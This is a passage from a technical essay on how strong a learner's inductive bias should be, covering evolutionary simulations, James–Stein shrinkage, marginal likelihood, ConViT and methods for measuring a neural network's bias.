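By then practically all the directions were right, so the best strength was 1. Average strength stayed below 1 because random mutations moved it towards the middle of its range, and the selection opposing them was weaker when there was less noise. At a noise rate of 0.1 per cent, raising one strength gene from 0 to 1 increases fitness by only about 0.1 per cent, so the average stayed close to 0.5.

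In a second experiment, the directions were again random but the average strength started at 0.86, and the first success came in generation 559. A rough calculation that ignores the noise explains the delay. A random built-in answer is wrong half the time, and a wrong one prevails with probability s, so the organism gets one combination right with probability 1 − s/2 and all 32 right with probability (1 − s/2)³². At an average strength of 0.5, the probability of getting all 32 right is about one in 10,000, so a population of 1,000 should produce a success about every ten generations. At 0.86, the probability is about one in 65 million.

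Selection has nothing to favour while every organism fails, so strength fell only because mutation moved it towards the middle. It had fallen to 0.66 by the first success, when an organism's odds of succeeding were about one in 370,000. The population then took 53 to 70 generations to reach an average fitness of 0.5, much as in the first experiment, and ended with nearly the same strengths. The strong, misdirected start delayed it by more than 500 generations but did not lower its final fitness. If strength had stayed at 1, the odds would have been one in 4.3 billion, so a success would have been unlikely among the ten million organisms in 10,000 generations.

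### Starting weak and ending strong

Turney then removed the strength genes and set the strength from outside, leaving only the directions to evolve. In three experiments the strength stayed fixed. In a fourth it rose steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 5,000 generations and then stayed at 1. These are the results at a noise rate of 1 per cent, with the first experiment included:

| Strength | Generation of first success | Generation when average fitness passed 0.5 | Final fitness |
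|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.25 | 1 | 24 | 0.77 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 10 | 208 | 0.84 |
| Fixed at 0.75 | 6,282 | 6,443 | 0.91 |
| Evolving | 5 | 69 | 0.92 |
| Raised from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

Among the fixed strengths, the weakest began improving soonest and the strongest reached the highest final fitness. The rising schedule both improved early and finished high, with a final fitness of 0.98 at all three noise rates. In the first generation its organisms relied only on their training, which gives a fitness of 0.73. A wrong direction lowers fitness only slightly while strength is low, and this penalty grows slowly, so selection had time to correct the directions before they had much effect.

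Turney concluded that a learner that adjusts its own bias should start with a weak bias and gradually strengthen it. But the gap between 0.98 and 0.92 arises because mutation could not change the strength once it was fixed at 1, so it is not evidence that the rising schedule took a better route than evolution did. Turney acknowledges that the evolving population would have reached the same level if its strength had also been held at 1 for the last 5,000 generations. Turney also states that the schedule has not been shown to be optimal, and the paper does not compare it with a faster or slower rise, or with one that stops below 1.

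Each row of the table is also a single run, which Turney chose as typical after finding that repeated runs behaved alike. The final fitness values are probably sound, since they average over 1,000 generations and can be checked. With every direction right, strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 should give 0.79, 0.85 and 0.92. The timings are less reliable. At a fixed strength of 0.75, the rough formula gives an average wait of about 3,400 generations for the first success. Luck probably explains most of the difference between the run at 1 per cent noise, which took 6,282 generations, and the runs at the two lower noise rates, which took 43 each.

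The advice to end with a strong bias depends on the true labels never changing. If one of the 32 labels did change, at a noise rate of 1 per cent, an organism with perfect instincts would drop from a fitness of 1 to about 0.01, because it could pass only when the test label for that combination was wrong. An organism that relied on its training would stay at 0.73.

The advice to start weak depends on the organism having a fairly accurate label for every combination. The bias in this simulation only overrides labels that may be wrong, whereas elsewhere an inductive bias is mainly needed to predict cases the learner hasn't seen. Without a label, even a mediocre direction is better than guessing at random, so there is much less reason to keep the bias weak. The schedule also runs over generations of learners, so it doesn't establish how strength should change within one training run.

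### Later tests

Later work has mostly tested one half of the lesson at a time. Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026), in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, studied the benefits of learning by comparing evolutionary algorithms that improve each candidate solution by local search before selection with algorithms that don't. Those with local search consistently did better. For one test problem, they also proved that the running time of the Baldwinian version, which doesn't pass the improvements on to offspring, stays at the same order as a parameter k grows, while the running time without local search rises steeply.

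Learning can also slow evolution down, because it can make up for poor genes and so hide them from selection. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) describes an earlier model with a single fitness peak, in which the ability to adapt sped up evolution when the peak was sharper than a bell curve and slowed it down when the peak was bell-shaped. A test that requires 32 correct answers out of 32 has about the sharpest peak possible, so it favours starting with a weak bias. In *Myths and Legends*, Turney warns that the best balance between learning and instinct need not follow the path that Baldwin described.

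Evolution can also improve a bias without replacing learning. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), a neural network with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 passes through its training data to reach a set standard, while networks evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. The evolved networks started from a better point, but they inherited no gradients from their ancestors' training and no weights that gradient training had adjusted. Most simulations of the Baldwin effect are simpler. According to *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), they use bit strings in environments that change slowly or not at all.

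How long an organism lives also affects how strong its bias should be. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) trained networks to choose repeatedly between two levers. One always pays 0. The other gives noisy payoffs whose average is fixed within a lifetime but varies around −1 between lifetimes. Always pulling the safe lever is best when the risky one is rarely better, and also when the risky one is often better but its payoffs are so noisy that finding out would take up too much of the lifetime. In terms of the noise rule, the harm from a bias in the wrong direction has to be weighed against what the learner can find out in the time it has, which may be very little.

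The networks learned these policies by gradient descent, so training can settle on instinct or learning without a genetic algorithm. The switch between the two was abrupt. Close to the boundary, Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting points, and some never tried the risky lever while others explored and learned. In a second task, a maze with rewards at different distances, networks trained for one length of life did worse when their lives were shorter or longer.

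Evolution may also strengthen some parts of a behaviour and leave others to learning. In the simulations of *What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity* (2020), selection tended to fix genetically the parts that mattered most to fitness, the parts that others depended on, and the parts that were hard to learn. Cultural inheritance of behaviour sometimes stopped or even reversed this genetic change. The 1996 simulation could not reveal such differences because its 32 combinations were all equally important and equally noisy.

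The closest biological parallel to the noise rule comes from experiments on fruit flies. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, bred flies for 30 generations while varying how reliable their experience was and how constant the best action remained. These two variables, which correspond roughly to p and c, together determined whether learning evolved. In a second experiment, after 40 generations, flies learned better about whichever cue, smell or colour, had been reliable in their environment. The results support the comparison behind the rule, though not its exact threshold. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, describe the literature that tests these ideas directly as small, and note that definitions of a changing environment differ between models.

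## How strong should a bias be when nobody knows whether it is right?

The best strength for a prior guess is k = s²/D², but a learner doesn't know D, the distance between the guess and the truth. In Turney's simulation, selection over thousands of generations produced a workable strength anyway. A single learner has to estimate D from data, or choose a bias that does little damage when its strength is wrong.

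### Trying several strengths

The simplest method is to set part of the data aside, train on the rest with several strengths of bias, and keep the strength that predicts the held-out part best. Cross-validation repeats this with a different part held out each time and averages the scores. The method assumes little except that the held-out cases resemble future ones.

Choosing a strength with held-out data requires enough of that data to tell the strengths apart. For a letter weighed ten times, with noise of 1 gram and a prior guess that is 1 gram off, strengths of 1 and 10 give mean squared errors of 0.091 and 0.275, which differ by less than 0.2. But a new reading typically misses the true weight by about a gram, so its squared distance from any sensible estimate is around 1 and could easily be 0 or 4. Thousands of held-out photographs are usually enough for such a comparison, but a handful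 of held-out readings would often make the wrong strength look better.

The best strength also depends on what the learner is for. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* applies ridge regression to data from 442 diabetes patients, using ten measurements to predict how far the disease will progress in a year. A penalty of 0.1 cut the standard error of one weight from 416 to 44 and changed the weight on "bad" cholesterol from 477 to −71. Yet the predictions were probably no more accurate, because the added statistical bias nearly cancelled the reduction in variance. There is therefore good reason to use this penalty when interpreting the weights, but almost none when only the predictions matter. According to the same chapter, there is no foolproof way to choose the penalty's strength.

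### The probability of the data before fitting

A second method, which needs no held-out data, is to choose the prior with the highest marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a model gives to the data before fitting any of them. For the oatmeal learners, this is the prior with the lowest total log loss, because that loss is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood. The method therefore picks the hard bias if the truth is "tasty if hot" and equal weights on all 256 rules if the truth is the more complicated rule. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes this as a common way to choose between inductive biases, because it trades off fit against complexity. A very flexible model spreads its probability over so many possible data sets that each gets little.

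The same method can set the strength of the guess about the letter. A normal prior of strength k scatters the true weight around the guess with variance s²/k, and the average of n readings scatters around the true weight with variance s²/n. Under this model, the gap d between the average and the guess has a variance of s²/k + s²/n. The observed gap is most probable when that variance equals d², which gives

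k = s² / (d² − s²/n)

This is the formula for the best strength, with D² replaced by an estimate, which is the squared gap minus the amount that noise in the readings would add on average. If ten readings with s = 1 average 1 gram away from the guess, k is 1.1. If they average less than 0.32 grams away, noise alone could explain the gap, so the formula no longer works and the best fit is an infinite k. The learner then adopts the guess outright, which is rash because a single gap can be small by luck. When the guess is really half a gram off, the best k is 4, but the learner adopts the guess outright more than a quarter of the time.

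A high marginal likelihood doesn't guarantee good predictions either. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) points out that it measures how probable the prior made the training data, whereas a user wants to know how well the model will predict after training. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. One learner gives the true coin a prior probability of one in a million and puts the rest on a coin that always lands heads. The first tail rules out the second coin, and from then on the learner's predictions use the correct probabilities. Another learner splits its prior between a fair coin and one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, so it can never identify the true coin. After 100 flips with 70 heads, the second learner's marginal likelihood is still about 130 times as high, because the first learner's later predictions have not yet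 offset the tiny probability it gave the first tail.

The paper's partial remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood, which scores only the later data, given the earlier data. If 35 of the last 50 flips are heads, the first learner scores about 60 times as high on them. The paper also warns against making the prior too adjustable. In one example, a neural network sets the centre of the prior, and tuning that network to maximize the marginal likelihood leads to poor, overconfident predictions outside the range of the training data. The marginal likelihood is also hard to compute for large networks. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* reports that the approximations that scale to them are too loose to help choose between models.

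### Estimating the error from many guesses

One gap says little about how far off a person's guesses tend to be, but many gaps together can say a lot. Suppose someone has N letters, a guess for each, and one reading of each from a scale with s = 1. Let S be the sum of the squared gaps between the readings and the guesses. If the true weights scatter around the guesses with variance A, each squared gap averages A + 1, so S is about N(A + 1). The best k is 1/A, which gives each guess a share 1/(A + 1) of the weight. One could estimate that share by N/S, but this is too high on average, because an unusually small S raises N/S by more than an unusually large S lowers it. With normal noise and weights, using N − 2 instead of N corrects this exactly. The result is the James–Stein estimator:

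estimate = guess + (1 − (N − 2)/S) × (reading − guess)

In 1961 James and Stein proved that with three or more letters, this estimator has a lower total expected squared error than the readings alone. This holds for any true weights and any guesses, as long as the guesses were fixed beforehand and the noise is normal and independent.

*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives a short proof. For any smooth estimator, the total expected squared error is the average of

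(squared distance moved from the readings) − N + 2 × (sensitivity to the readings)

where the sensitivity is the amount by which each estimate changes per unit change in its own reading, added up over the letters. Estimates that simply repeat the readings move nowhere and have a sensitivity of N, so their error is N. The James–Stein estimates move a squared distance of (N − 2)²/S, and their sensitivity is N − (N − 2)²/S. Adding these up gives an expected error of

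N − (N − 2)² × (average of 1/S)

The subtracted term is positive whenever N is at least 3. With one or two letters, any method that does better than the readings for some true weights does worse for others.

Here are the totals for ten letters when every guess is off by the same amount, compared with a guess that always counts as one reading:

| Each guess off by | Readings alone | Guess with k = 1 | James–Stein |
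|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 253 | 9.9 |

The fixed strength is slightly better when it happens to suit the guesses, and disastrous when they are far off. The James–Stein estimator avoids the disaster because bad guesses make S large. When they are all off by 10 grams, S is around 1,010 and each estimate moves less than 1 per cent of the way to its guess. (If S happens to fall below N − 2, the formula overshoots the guess, so a common variant stops there.)

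The theorem would still hold if the letters were replaced with unrelated objects. But the table shows that the improvement is small when the guesses are poor, so in practice the method is most useful for related quantities, where a single guess is roughly right for most of them.

### Single cases can lose

The theorem applies to the total error, so the estimate for an unusual case can still get worse. In a simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, nine of ten true means lay between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was 4. Averaged over 1,000 runs, shrinking the estimates towards zero lowered the total squared error from 10.1 to 8.1. It reduced the error for each of the nine ordinary cases but raised it from 1.08 to 2.04 for the tenth.

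The best-known example comes from baseball. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris used the method to predict 18 players' batting averages for the rest of the 1970 season from 45 early attempts each. The method moves each player's average towards the group's average. Because the group's average is also estimated from the data, the theorem needs at least four players. The total squared error of the predictions was 72 per cent lower than that of the early averages alone.

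*James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* uses a partly artificial version of these data, with 90 attempts per player, and simulates the early season 1,000 times. The estimator did better than the player's own average for 14 players and worse for four, the two best and the two worst hitters. Roberto Clemente's true average was 0.346, and all 1,000 estimates for him were too low. One remedy is to let no estimate move more than one standard error from the player's own average. This lowers the typical error for Clemente from 0.077 to 0.056, compared with 0.049 without shrinkage, and keeps most of the benefit for the group. A better remedy would use what baseball fans knew, that Clemente had led the league in previous years and didn't belong in a group of ordinary hitters. How strong the bias should be depends on which cases one counts as related, and one has to decide that before applying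 the formula.

### Simple rules as infinitely strong priors

People often decide with rules that ignore most of the available information. To predict which of two football teams will win, someone may use tallying, which means counting how many cues, such as league position or playing at home, favour each team. Another rule, take-the-best, uses only the most reliable cue that distinguishes the teams. Such rules sometimes predict better than linear regression, which estimates a weight for every cue. On one data set of house prices, take-the-best predicted better than regression with 20 training cases but worse with 100.

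Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved that Bayesian learners arrive at both rules when their priors become infinitely strong. For tallying, the learner predicts from a weighted sum of cues and knows in advance which way each cue points. The prior on each weight is half a bell curve starting at zero, and a narrower curve means a stronger prior. As the curve narrows, all the weights shrink towards zero, but the choice between two teams depends only on the ratios between the weights. These ratios approach 1 whatever the training data are, so the cues end up equally weighted, as in tallying. With a very wide curve, the learner becomes ordinary regression with the signs of the weights fixed.

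Parpart and colleagues tested the strengths in between on 20 data sets that earlier researchers had used to compare such rules with regression. An intermediate strength predicted best on all 20, whatever the size of the training sample. The same was true of a second model, which moves from regression to take-the-best by gradually suppressing information about correlations between cues. They conclude that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best policy, because a learner can use all of it and reduce its influence with a suitable prior.

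The result depends on cues differing in usefulness, as they seem to in these data sets. If all cues were equally useful, tallying's assumption would be exactly right and an infinitely strong bias toward it would be best. The experiment shows that a good intermediate strength existed for each data set, but the best strengths could be identified only from the test results, and a learner would have to find a good one without them.

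The strength of a prior matters less when its centre is well chosen. Ridge regression pulls every weight towards zero, so too strong a penalty reduces it to guessing. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2022), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, instead pulled the weights towards those of a simple rule that they had first fitted to the training data. On the same 20 data sets, with 50 training pairs each, the models stayed reasonably accurate at every penalty strength, because even the strongest penalty left them with a sensible rule. Strong penalties did a lot of harm when the centre was a set of regression weights shuffled among the cues, so moving the centre away from zero was not enough by itself.

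### Keeping every function available

Andrew Gordon Wilson, whose *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* argues for soft biases over restrictions, illustrates the case with a polynomial, a weighted sum of powers of x. A traditional way to avoid overfitting is to forbid high powers. Wilson instead allows them but penalises them more heavily:

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ²

where wⱼ is the weight on xʲ and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a weight of 1 on x adds 2 to the loss, and a weight of 1 on x¹⁰ adds 1,024. If the data lie on a straight line, many high-degree polynomials fit them perfectly, but the line has the lowest penalty. If the data curve in a complicated way, the improvement in fit eventually outweighs the penalty.

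Wilson fitted a degree-2 polynomial, a degree-15 polynomial, and a degree-15 polynomial with this kind of penalty to data from three functions of different complexity. Over 100 repetitions, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others at every training size. Wilson cites similar results for neural networks, where a soft preference for rotational symmetry often worked as well on molecules as building the symmetry into the network, and much better on data where the symmetry was only approximate or absent.

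The prior also affects whether the marginal likelihood favours a large model. A standard textbook by Christopher Bishop uses the marginal likelihood to select a polynomial of intermediate degree. Wilson attributes this result to a prior that treats all powers alike, because a high-degree polynomial drawn from that prior usually varies too wildly to resemble the data. With a prior that shrinks the coefficients of higher powers more, the marginal likelihood can favour a polynomial of arbitrarily high degree.

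Wilson relies on a bound similar to Haussler's, but with ln(1/P) in place of ln|H|, where P is the prior probability of the hypothesis the learner chooses. Adding a billion functions to the space barely loosens this bound if together they receive only a tiny part of the prior.

Soft biases reduce the harm from choosing the wrong strength, but someone still has to choose γ, and the ranking may be wrong. If the true function is x¹⁰, this penalty pushes the learner towards lower powers until there is enough data to outweigh it.

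### A convolution that can loosen

In 2021 a team from the École Normale Supérieure and Facebook applied the same idea to image recognition. Vision transformers cut an image into small patches. For each patch, an attention layer calculates how relevant every other patch is, converts these scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the patches. A convolution, by contrast, always combines a patch with the same neighbours. It needs fewer training images, but it can't relate distant parts of a picture in one step.

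d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, built attention layers that start out close to convolutions. An attention layer has several heads, each of which calculates its own shares. In the medium-sized ConViT there are nine, and at the start each looks at a different position in a 3-by-3 neighbourhood. A head's score for a patch falls with the squared distance from its assigned position, multiplied by a number α. At α = 2, a head gives about 62 per cent of its positional attention to the assigned patch and most of the rest to the patches next to it. With a large α it looks only at the assigned patch, and nine such heads together can act as an exact 3-by-3 convolution.

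Each head also calculates a second set of shares from the content of the patches, as in an ordinary transformer. A learned gate mixes the two:

attention = g × (shares by position) + (1 − g) × (shares by content)

The gate g is a smooth function of a learned number λ and always lies between 0 and 1. Each λ starts at 1, so g starts at about 0.73. Starting with a much larger λ would make the layer depend almost entirely on position, but g might then get stuck near 1. In an earlier design, d'Ascoli and colleagues added the position and content scores together before turning them into shares. The strong position scores swamped the content scores, which helped accuracy early in training but hurt it later. So a soft bias can act like a hard one if training has no practical way to reduce it.

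They trained the network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By the end of training, the average gate had fallen in all ten gated layers. It was practically zero in layers 6 to 10, but in layers 1 to 5 some heads still relied heavily on position. The bias towards fixed neighbours was apparently useful only in the early layers, and separate gates let the network keep it there.

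This table compares its accuracy with that of DeiT, a slightly smaller ordinary vision transformer, for different shares of the training images:

| Share of training images | DeiT | ConViT |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.8% | 47.8% |
| 10% | 48.0% | 59.6% |
| 30% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| 50% | 74.6% | 78.2% |
| 100% | 79.9% | 81.4% |

The advantage shrinks as the data grow, as one would expect of a helpful soft bias. But the convolutional initialisation and the learned gates explain less than half of the advantage. In a larger model trained on 10 per cent of the images, accuracy was 47.8 per cent for the ordinary transformer and 59.7 per cent for the full ConViT. A version with positional attention, but with random initialisation and gates fixed at one half, reached 54.6 per cent. When the first ten attention layers were frozen as convolutions, accuracy was 54.3 per cent with 10 per cent of the images,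 and slightly below the ordinary transformer's with all the images.

A bias that loosens during training can loosen too much. *Towards Flexible Inductive Bias via Progressive Reparameterization Scheduling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compared the smallest versions of ConViT and DeiT using only 1 per cent of ImageNet. ConViT classified 6.1 per cent of images correctly and DeiT 6.4 per cent, while a small convolutional network managed 13.9 per cent. Lee and colleagues argue that a convolutional start alone isn't a strong enough bias when data are this scarce.

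Lee and colleagues keep each layer as a true convolution for a set time, then convert it into an attention layer that initially calculates the same thing. The layers convert at even intervals, from last to first. With six layers and 400 passes through the data, the last layer converts after about 57 passes and the first after about 343. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, this method reached 79.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.7 per cent for an earlier method that trains a convolutional network and then converts it in a single step. But the earlier method reached 78.7 per cent when its convolutions covered a larger neighbourhood, so the schedule may matter less than the size of the convolution. Lee and colleagues also note that nothing guarantees that a steady pace is best.

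### An intermediate strength of feature learning

A network's training procedure can also be too strongly or too weakly biased. In some settings, training barely changes a network's initial features and mostly reweights them. In others it reshapes them heavily, which researchers call strong feature learning. Multiplying the network's output by a constant c and dividing the learning rate by c controls how much the features change, with a smaller c giving stronger feature learning.

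In *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) found that four standard image networks generalised best with a bias of intermediate strength, although many theorists have held that a stronger bias is better given enough training time. They trained each network on CIFAR-100 until it got more than 99 per cent of its training images right. In one network, the usual setting of c = 1 gave at most 53.6 per cent accuracy on new images, while c = 1/16 gave 59.8 per cent. In a further experiment with generated pictures of dogs, the strength mattered more when the pictures varied in more ways.

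Yeom and colleagues explain the result with a small two-layer network that has to separate two noisy classes. Under strong feature learning, its units turn towards the average of the training examples in their class before the training error falls much. The final predictor therefore lies within a narrow cone around that average. With a finite sample, the average points in a slightly wrong direction, so a very narrow cone may not contain the best predictor, a problem they call over-alignment. Under weaker feature learning, the cone is wide enough to contain the best predictor, but it also contains many worse ones, so the network may overfit. Over-alignment corresponds to approximation error and overfitting to estimation error, with the cone as the hypothesis space.

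The theory assumes unusually tidy training data and leaves out common techniques such as data augmentation, so the experiments are better evidence that the optimum exists. The theory also predicts that the best strength of feature learning increases with the amount of data, because the average of the examples then points in a more accurate direction. Experiments with five-layer networks agreed with this prediction.

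### Should strength rise or fall over time?

ConViT starts with a strong bias and relaxes it, while Turney advised starting with a weak bias and strengthening it. Both can be right, because data about the current task reduce the need for a prior guess, and experience with earlier tasks can make that guess more accurate.

Suppose someone receives many letters from the same sender. The true weights vary around the sender's average with a variance of 0.25, and the scale's noise variance is 1. The person has weighed each of N earlier letters once and uses the average of those readings as the guess for the next letter. The guess's expected squared error is 0.25 + 1.25/N. The first part is there because letters differ, and the second because the average of a few noisy readings is uncertain. The best k is one divided by this error. The last three columns show how much of the weight the guess should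 then have in the estimate:

| Earlier letters | Best k | After 1 reading | After 10 readings | After 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 40% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 67% | 17% | 2% |
| 25 | 3.3 | 77% | 25% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 80% | 28% | 4% |

The guess should count for less with each additional reading of the same letter and for more with each new letter from the sender. Its best strength levels off at 4 as more letters arrive, because the letters differ from one another.

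Another reason for caution early on is that a learner usually has to estimate how much the letters vary, which the person here already knows. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows how much this adds to the expected error when the centre of the prior is known. The error exceeds that of the ideal strength by a fraction 2/(NA), where N is the number of letters and A is the variance of their true values. When A is 0.25, the excess is 80 per cent for ten letters and 8 per cent for 100.

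Neural networks only partly fit this account. ConViT's gates relax over repeated passes through the same images, so new data aren't the only cause. The convolutional layers also speed up early training. With nine of them, test accuracy after 20 passes was almost double that of the ordinary transformer. Feature learning also differs, because its bias favours an average taken from the current task. More data on that task improve the direction of the bias, so its best strength rises even without earlier tasks.

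Strengthening a bias across tasks also relies on future tasks resembling past ones. If the sender switches to letters that are 10 grams heavier, a person who keeps k at 4 and weighs ten of them once each will have a total squared error of about 640, compared with 10 for the readings alone. The James–Stein formula with the same outdated guess would give a total of 9.9.

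## How are the direction and strength of a learner's bias measured?

The person weighing letters chose both the guess and its strength k, so there was no need to measure them. A neural network's bias comes from its architecture, its training procedure and any earlier training. Nobody writes it down as a guess and a strength, so researchers have to infer its direction and strength from how the network generalises.

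### Two rules that fit the same data

The most direct way to find the direction of a bias is to train the learner on data that two rules fit equally well, then test it on cases where the rules disagree. In Gordon and desJardins's toy blocks example, how the learner classifies the small blue sphere shows whether it generalised by shape or by colour.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, applied the method to RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They fine-tuned it, which means that they gave an already trained model some further training on a narrow task. The task was to sort sentences into two classes. In one version, every training sentence in the first class has a main verb in "-ing" and also contains the word "the", while no sentence in the second class has either. Here are some simplified examples:

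| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, first class | The cats who eat mice are purring | yes | yes |
| Training, second class | Cats who are eating mice purr | no | no |
| Test | Cats who eat mice are purring | yes | no |
| Test | The cats who are eating mice purr | no | yes |

A model that has learned the rule about verbs puts the first test sentence in the first class, while one that has learned the rule about "the" puts the second sentence there.

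Warstadt and colleagues made 20 such tasks, each pairing a grammatical feature with a superficial one, such as sentence length or capitalization. They score a model by the correlation between its answers on the test sentences and the answers implied by the grammatical rule. The score is 1 if the model always follows the grammatical rule, −1 if it always follows the superficial one, and 0 if it favours neither. A model that follows the grammatical rule on 90 per cent of the test sentences in each class scores 0.8.

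The test is valid only if the model can detect both features. A model that couldn't recognise a main verb would seem to prefer the rule about "the" only because it had no alternative. Warstadt and colleagues therefore also trained each model on every feature separately, with unambiguous data, and discarded its results for any feature it failed to learn. They also built the test sentences from different templates than the training sentences, so that a model couldn't succeed by recognising a template.

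The study tested 12 models trained from scratch on between 1 million and 1 billion words, along with the published RoBERTa-base, which had seen about 30 billion. Only RoBERTa-base favoured the grammatical rules with any regularity, and even it often followed the superficial ones. The results also varied with the pair of rules. Most of the models preferred grammar to sentence length, but they strongly preferred capital letters to grammar. So a test like this measures a preference between two particular rules, not their rank among all the rules the model might learn. A score near 0 may mean that the model has found a third rule.

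The result can also depend on how varied the training data are. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models trained on prompts that follow abstract rules. In some versions, particular symbols were tied to particular roles in the rule, so a model could answer either by applying the rule or by remembering which symbol goes where. The test prompts reversed these ties. With a vocabulary of 100 symbols and two rules, models trained with the strongest ties failed the reversed test. With a larger vocabulary, models passed it regardless of how strong the ties were, probably because more symbols mean more associations to remember, while the rule stays the same. An ambiguous test therefore shows which rule a learner prefers given a certain amount and variety of data.

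### Many small tasks with random labels

An ambiguous test requires the experimenter to name two rival rules. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly whether a trained model generalises in terms of the hidden states that produced its data. Their main examples are board games and planets.

In the board game Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. If a model trained on move sequences has learned to keep track of the board, it should treat two such sequences alike in any new task that depends only on the board. To test this, Vafa and colleagues give each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on a small set of labelled games, and record its predictions for other games. They then repeat the process with new random labels. Because many labellings are possible, they look for a pattern in the predictions instead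 of marking each one right or wrong. Two sequences that lead to the same board should get the same prediction every time, and two that lead to different boards should not consistently get the same prediction.

This gives two scores, one for treating games with the same board alike and one for telling apart games with different boards. In the published results, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are needed because a model that gives every game the same answer gets a perfect score on the first and fails the second.

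A transformer trained on Othello games predicted a legal next move about 90 per cent of the time. On the probe, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The same architecture with random initial weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training barely changed the first score and lowered the second. Vafa and colleagues found one reason, which is that the trained models gave more similar predictions for two different boards if the same next moves were legal on both. Their bias was towards the set of legal moves, which is all a model needs to predict the next move, and away from the full board.

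The planet example shows that accurate predictions reveal little about the direction of a learner's bias. A transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. When they gave a learner the true masses and positions, the search found the correct law in all five.

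The probe still requires someone to propose the states. But its scores seem to measure something useful, because the models that scored higher on Othello also learned new tasks about the board more easily, such as working out which colour has more pieces.

### The patterns an architecture separates most easily

Fine-tuning tests measure the combined bias of an architecture and its earlier training. *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to measure the architecture's bias alone, before any training.

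A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 1,024 numbers, or a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern, such as faint vertical stripes. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built many sets of artificial images, each set with its own pattern. They added the pattern to every image in one class, subtracted it from every image in the other, and filled all the other directions with noise three times as strong. A flat boundary separates the classes perfectly in every set, so a learner that treated all directions alike would do equally well on each.

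Nearly all the standard convolutional networks learned the 10,000 training images almost perfectly, but on new images they did well for some patterns and badly for others. Even DenseNet, a very large network, generalised for only a few patterns, and simple logistic regression did better. Much of the difference between patterns came from pooling layers, which shrink an image by combining neighbouring pixels and can blur fine stripes. Without these layers, the networks did about equally well on all patterns, and better overall, even though removing the layers makes a network more flexible.

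Training a network on every possible pattern would take far too long. Neural anisotropy directions provide the same information without training. They are a list of patterns at right angles to one another, ordered by how easily the architecture separates classes that differ in them. To find them, one gives the network random initial weights and calculates how much its output changes when each pixel changes slightly. After repeating this for many sets of random weights, one looks for the pattern with the largest average squared effect on the output. That is the first direction. The second is the most influential pattern at right angles to the first, and so on. (In mathematical terms, they are the eigenvectors of the average outer product of the input gradient with itself.)

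For example, suppose a tiny network has two inputs and calculates

output = a × x₁ + b × 0.1 × x₂

where the weights a and b start at random values with mean 0 and variance 1. The average squared effect of x₁ is 1 and that of x₂ is 0.01, so x₁ comes first. Nothing prevents this network from relying on x₂ alone. But to respond to x₂ as strongly as to x₁, it needs a b ten times as large as a, and training changes b more slowly because b has less effect on the output.

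On the artificial images, accuracy fell steadily from the first directions to the last. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also tested the ordering on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They added a faint pattern to each training photograph that indicated its class, so a network could rely on either the pattern or the picture. The network relied on the pattern when it lay along one of the first directions, and then did very badly on unaltered photographs. When the pattern lay along one of the last directions, the network learned from the pictures almost as if the pattern weren't there.

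In another experiment, they reversed the order of the directions in the photographs, moving whatever lay along the first direction to the last, and so on. This lost no information, and the networks still learned the training photographs almost perfectly, but they did much worse on new ones. The architectures were the same, so the direction and strength of their bias were the same. Only the bias's agreement with the data had changed, which makes this an unusually clean test of its correctness.

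The method has a narrower scope than the fine-tuning tests. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that their results mostly concern classes that can be separated without errors, and they did not extend the method to transformers. But it also gives some indication of how strong a bias is. If the sensitivity falls quickly from one direction to the next, the architecture strongly favours a few patterns. The sensitivity fell fastest in two of the networks that do best on ordinary photographs, so a strong bias does not hurt performance on those images.

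### Counting hypotheses

The oldest measures of strength, Rendell's bits and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, depend on what a learner can choose.

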